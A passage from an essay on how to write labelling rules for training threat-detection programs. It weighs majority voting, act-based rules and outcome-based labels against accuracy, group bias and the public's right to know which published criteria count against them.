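Bolinger's account suggests asking raters about acts instead of impressions. Rather than "Is this man about to attack?", raters answer narrower questions, such as how close he is standing and whether a weapon is visible. A written rule then turns their answers into a label. If the rule requires a visible weapon, a blow or a spoken threat, the jacket recording and the six others are all labeled "no attack". Five of those six other labels are right, compared with three for majority voting, but the one mistake is the man with the knife. Majority voting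 labels him correctly but raises three false alarms. If missing a knife is much worse than three false alarms, majority voting may be better even though it is less accurate.

The most direct rule is to label the recording with what the man took out. This corrects errors that every rater shares, but it works only when we reliably know how the recording ends, and official records can themselves be biased.

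| Labelling rule | Correct out of six | Labels the knife an attack? | Jacket recording (phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | Yes | Attack |
| Average of switched versions | 6 | Yes | Attack |
| Visible acts only | 5 | No | No attack |
| What he took out | 6 | Yes | No attack |

Training a program on outcomes doesn't satisfy every norm. The program will use any cue that helps it predict outcomes, including a man's group. If group B's rate of attack were twelve times group A's, the program would learn to give the same gesture a 2% chance of being an attack from a man in group A and a 20% chance from a man in group B. It would be a better Bayesian than any of the raters, and no stereotype would distort its estimates, but Armour's objection would still apply in full. Nguyen and Lin found something similar with neighbourhood names, which carried both real information about crime and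 a penalty for Hispanic residents. To rule out both kinds of unfairness, the engineer would have to train the program on outcomes and also require its answer to stay the same when the group cues are switched. This requirement will reduce accuracy somewhat when base rates differ.

The wording of the question matters too, even when no social group is involved. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, asked some raters factual questions about an item, such as whether a dog in a picture looked aggressive. They asked others whether the same item broke a stated rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building. The factual answers implied more rule violations than the second group reported, and models trained on those answers also predicted more violations.

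The 2023 experiment is a warning for anyone who wants to label acts and then apply a rule to the labels. People who know that their answer will count against someone seem to apply the rule less strictly, and descriptions collected without that knowledge miss this leniency. But whether a dog "looks aggressive" is an impression, much like whether a man looks threatening, and the two sets of raters would have less room to disagree about whether the dog is biting someone. If raters instead judge the violation directly, their shared sense of what is threatening comes back into the label. The experiment shows that asking what an act looks like and asking whether it breaks a rule aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the more lenient answers are right.

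Three years later, Khazaie and colleagues built a norm into the scoring by counting "Cannot tell" as the right answer about a face. The same answer would suit the jacket recording, which stops before the object appears. A labelling project could allow that answer and let a majority replace it with "attack" only if someone can point to evidence in the recording.

### Who writes the rule

A norm can be as flawed as the people who write it. Holroyd and Picinali mention an 1896 ruling in which the US Supreme Court found racially segregated travel reasonable by referring to established custom. The judges were applying a legal standard, but they relied on the prejudice of their time to decide what was reasonable. Replacing the typical person with a norm therefore doesn't guarantee a better result. Its advantage is that people can criticise a written rule line by line, which they can't do with eighty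 votes given without reasons.

A company may keep its labelling guidelines private, whereas courts publish their rules. Bolinger's publicity condition suggests that this secrecy is unfair when a label can send police to someone's home, because people can't avoid a gesture if they don't know that it counts against them. Publishing the guidelines would also let attackers read them, a problem that Bolinger partly answers by choosing signals that attackers have their own reasons to give. For example, a robber who needs to show his knife can't hide it just because the guidelines mention knives.

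But a visible knife is also a late signal. She wants signals early enough to give the defender a better chance than waiting for certainty would, but earlier signals tend to catch more harmless people. A town that labels every fast reach as a threat gets its warning a second or two sooner, but it also sends the police after many people who were reaching for a phone. The residents who want the earlier warning and the young men who will be stopped because of it may never agree on which movements should count as threats. If the town publishes its list of these movements, the young men can at least learn what will bring the police and object to any movement they can't reasonably avoid.
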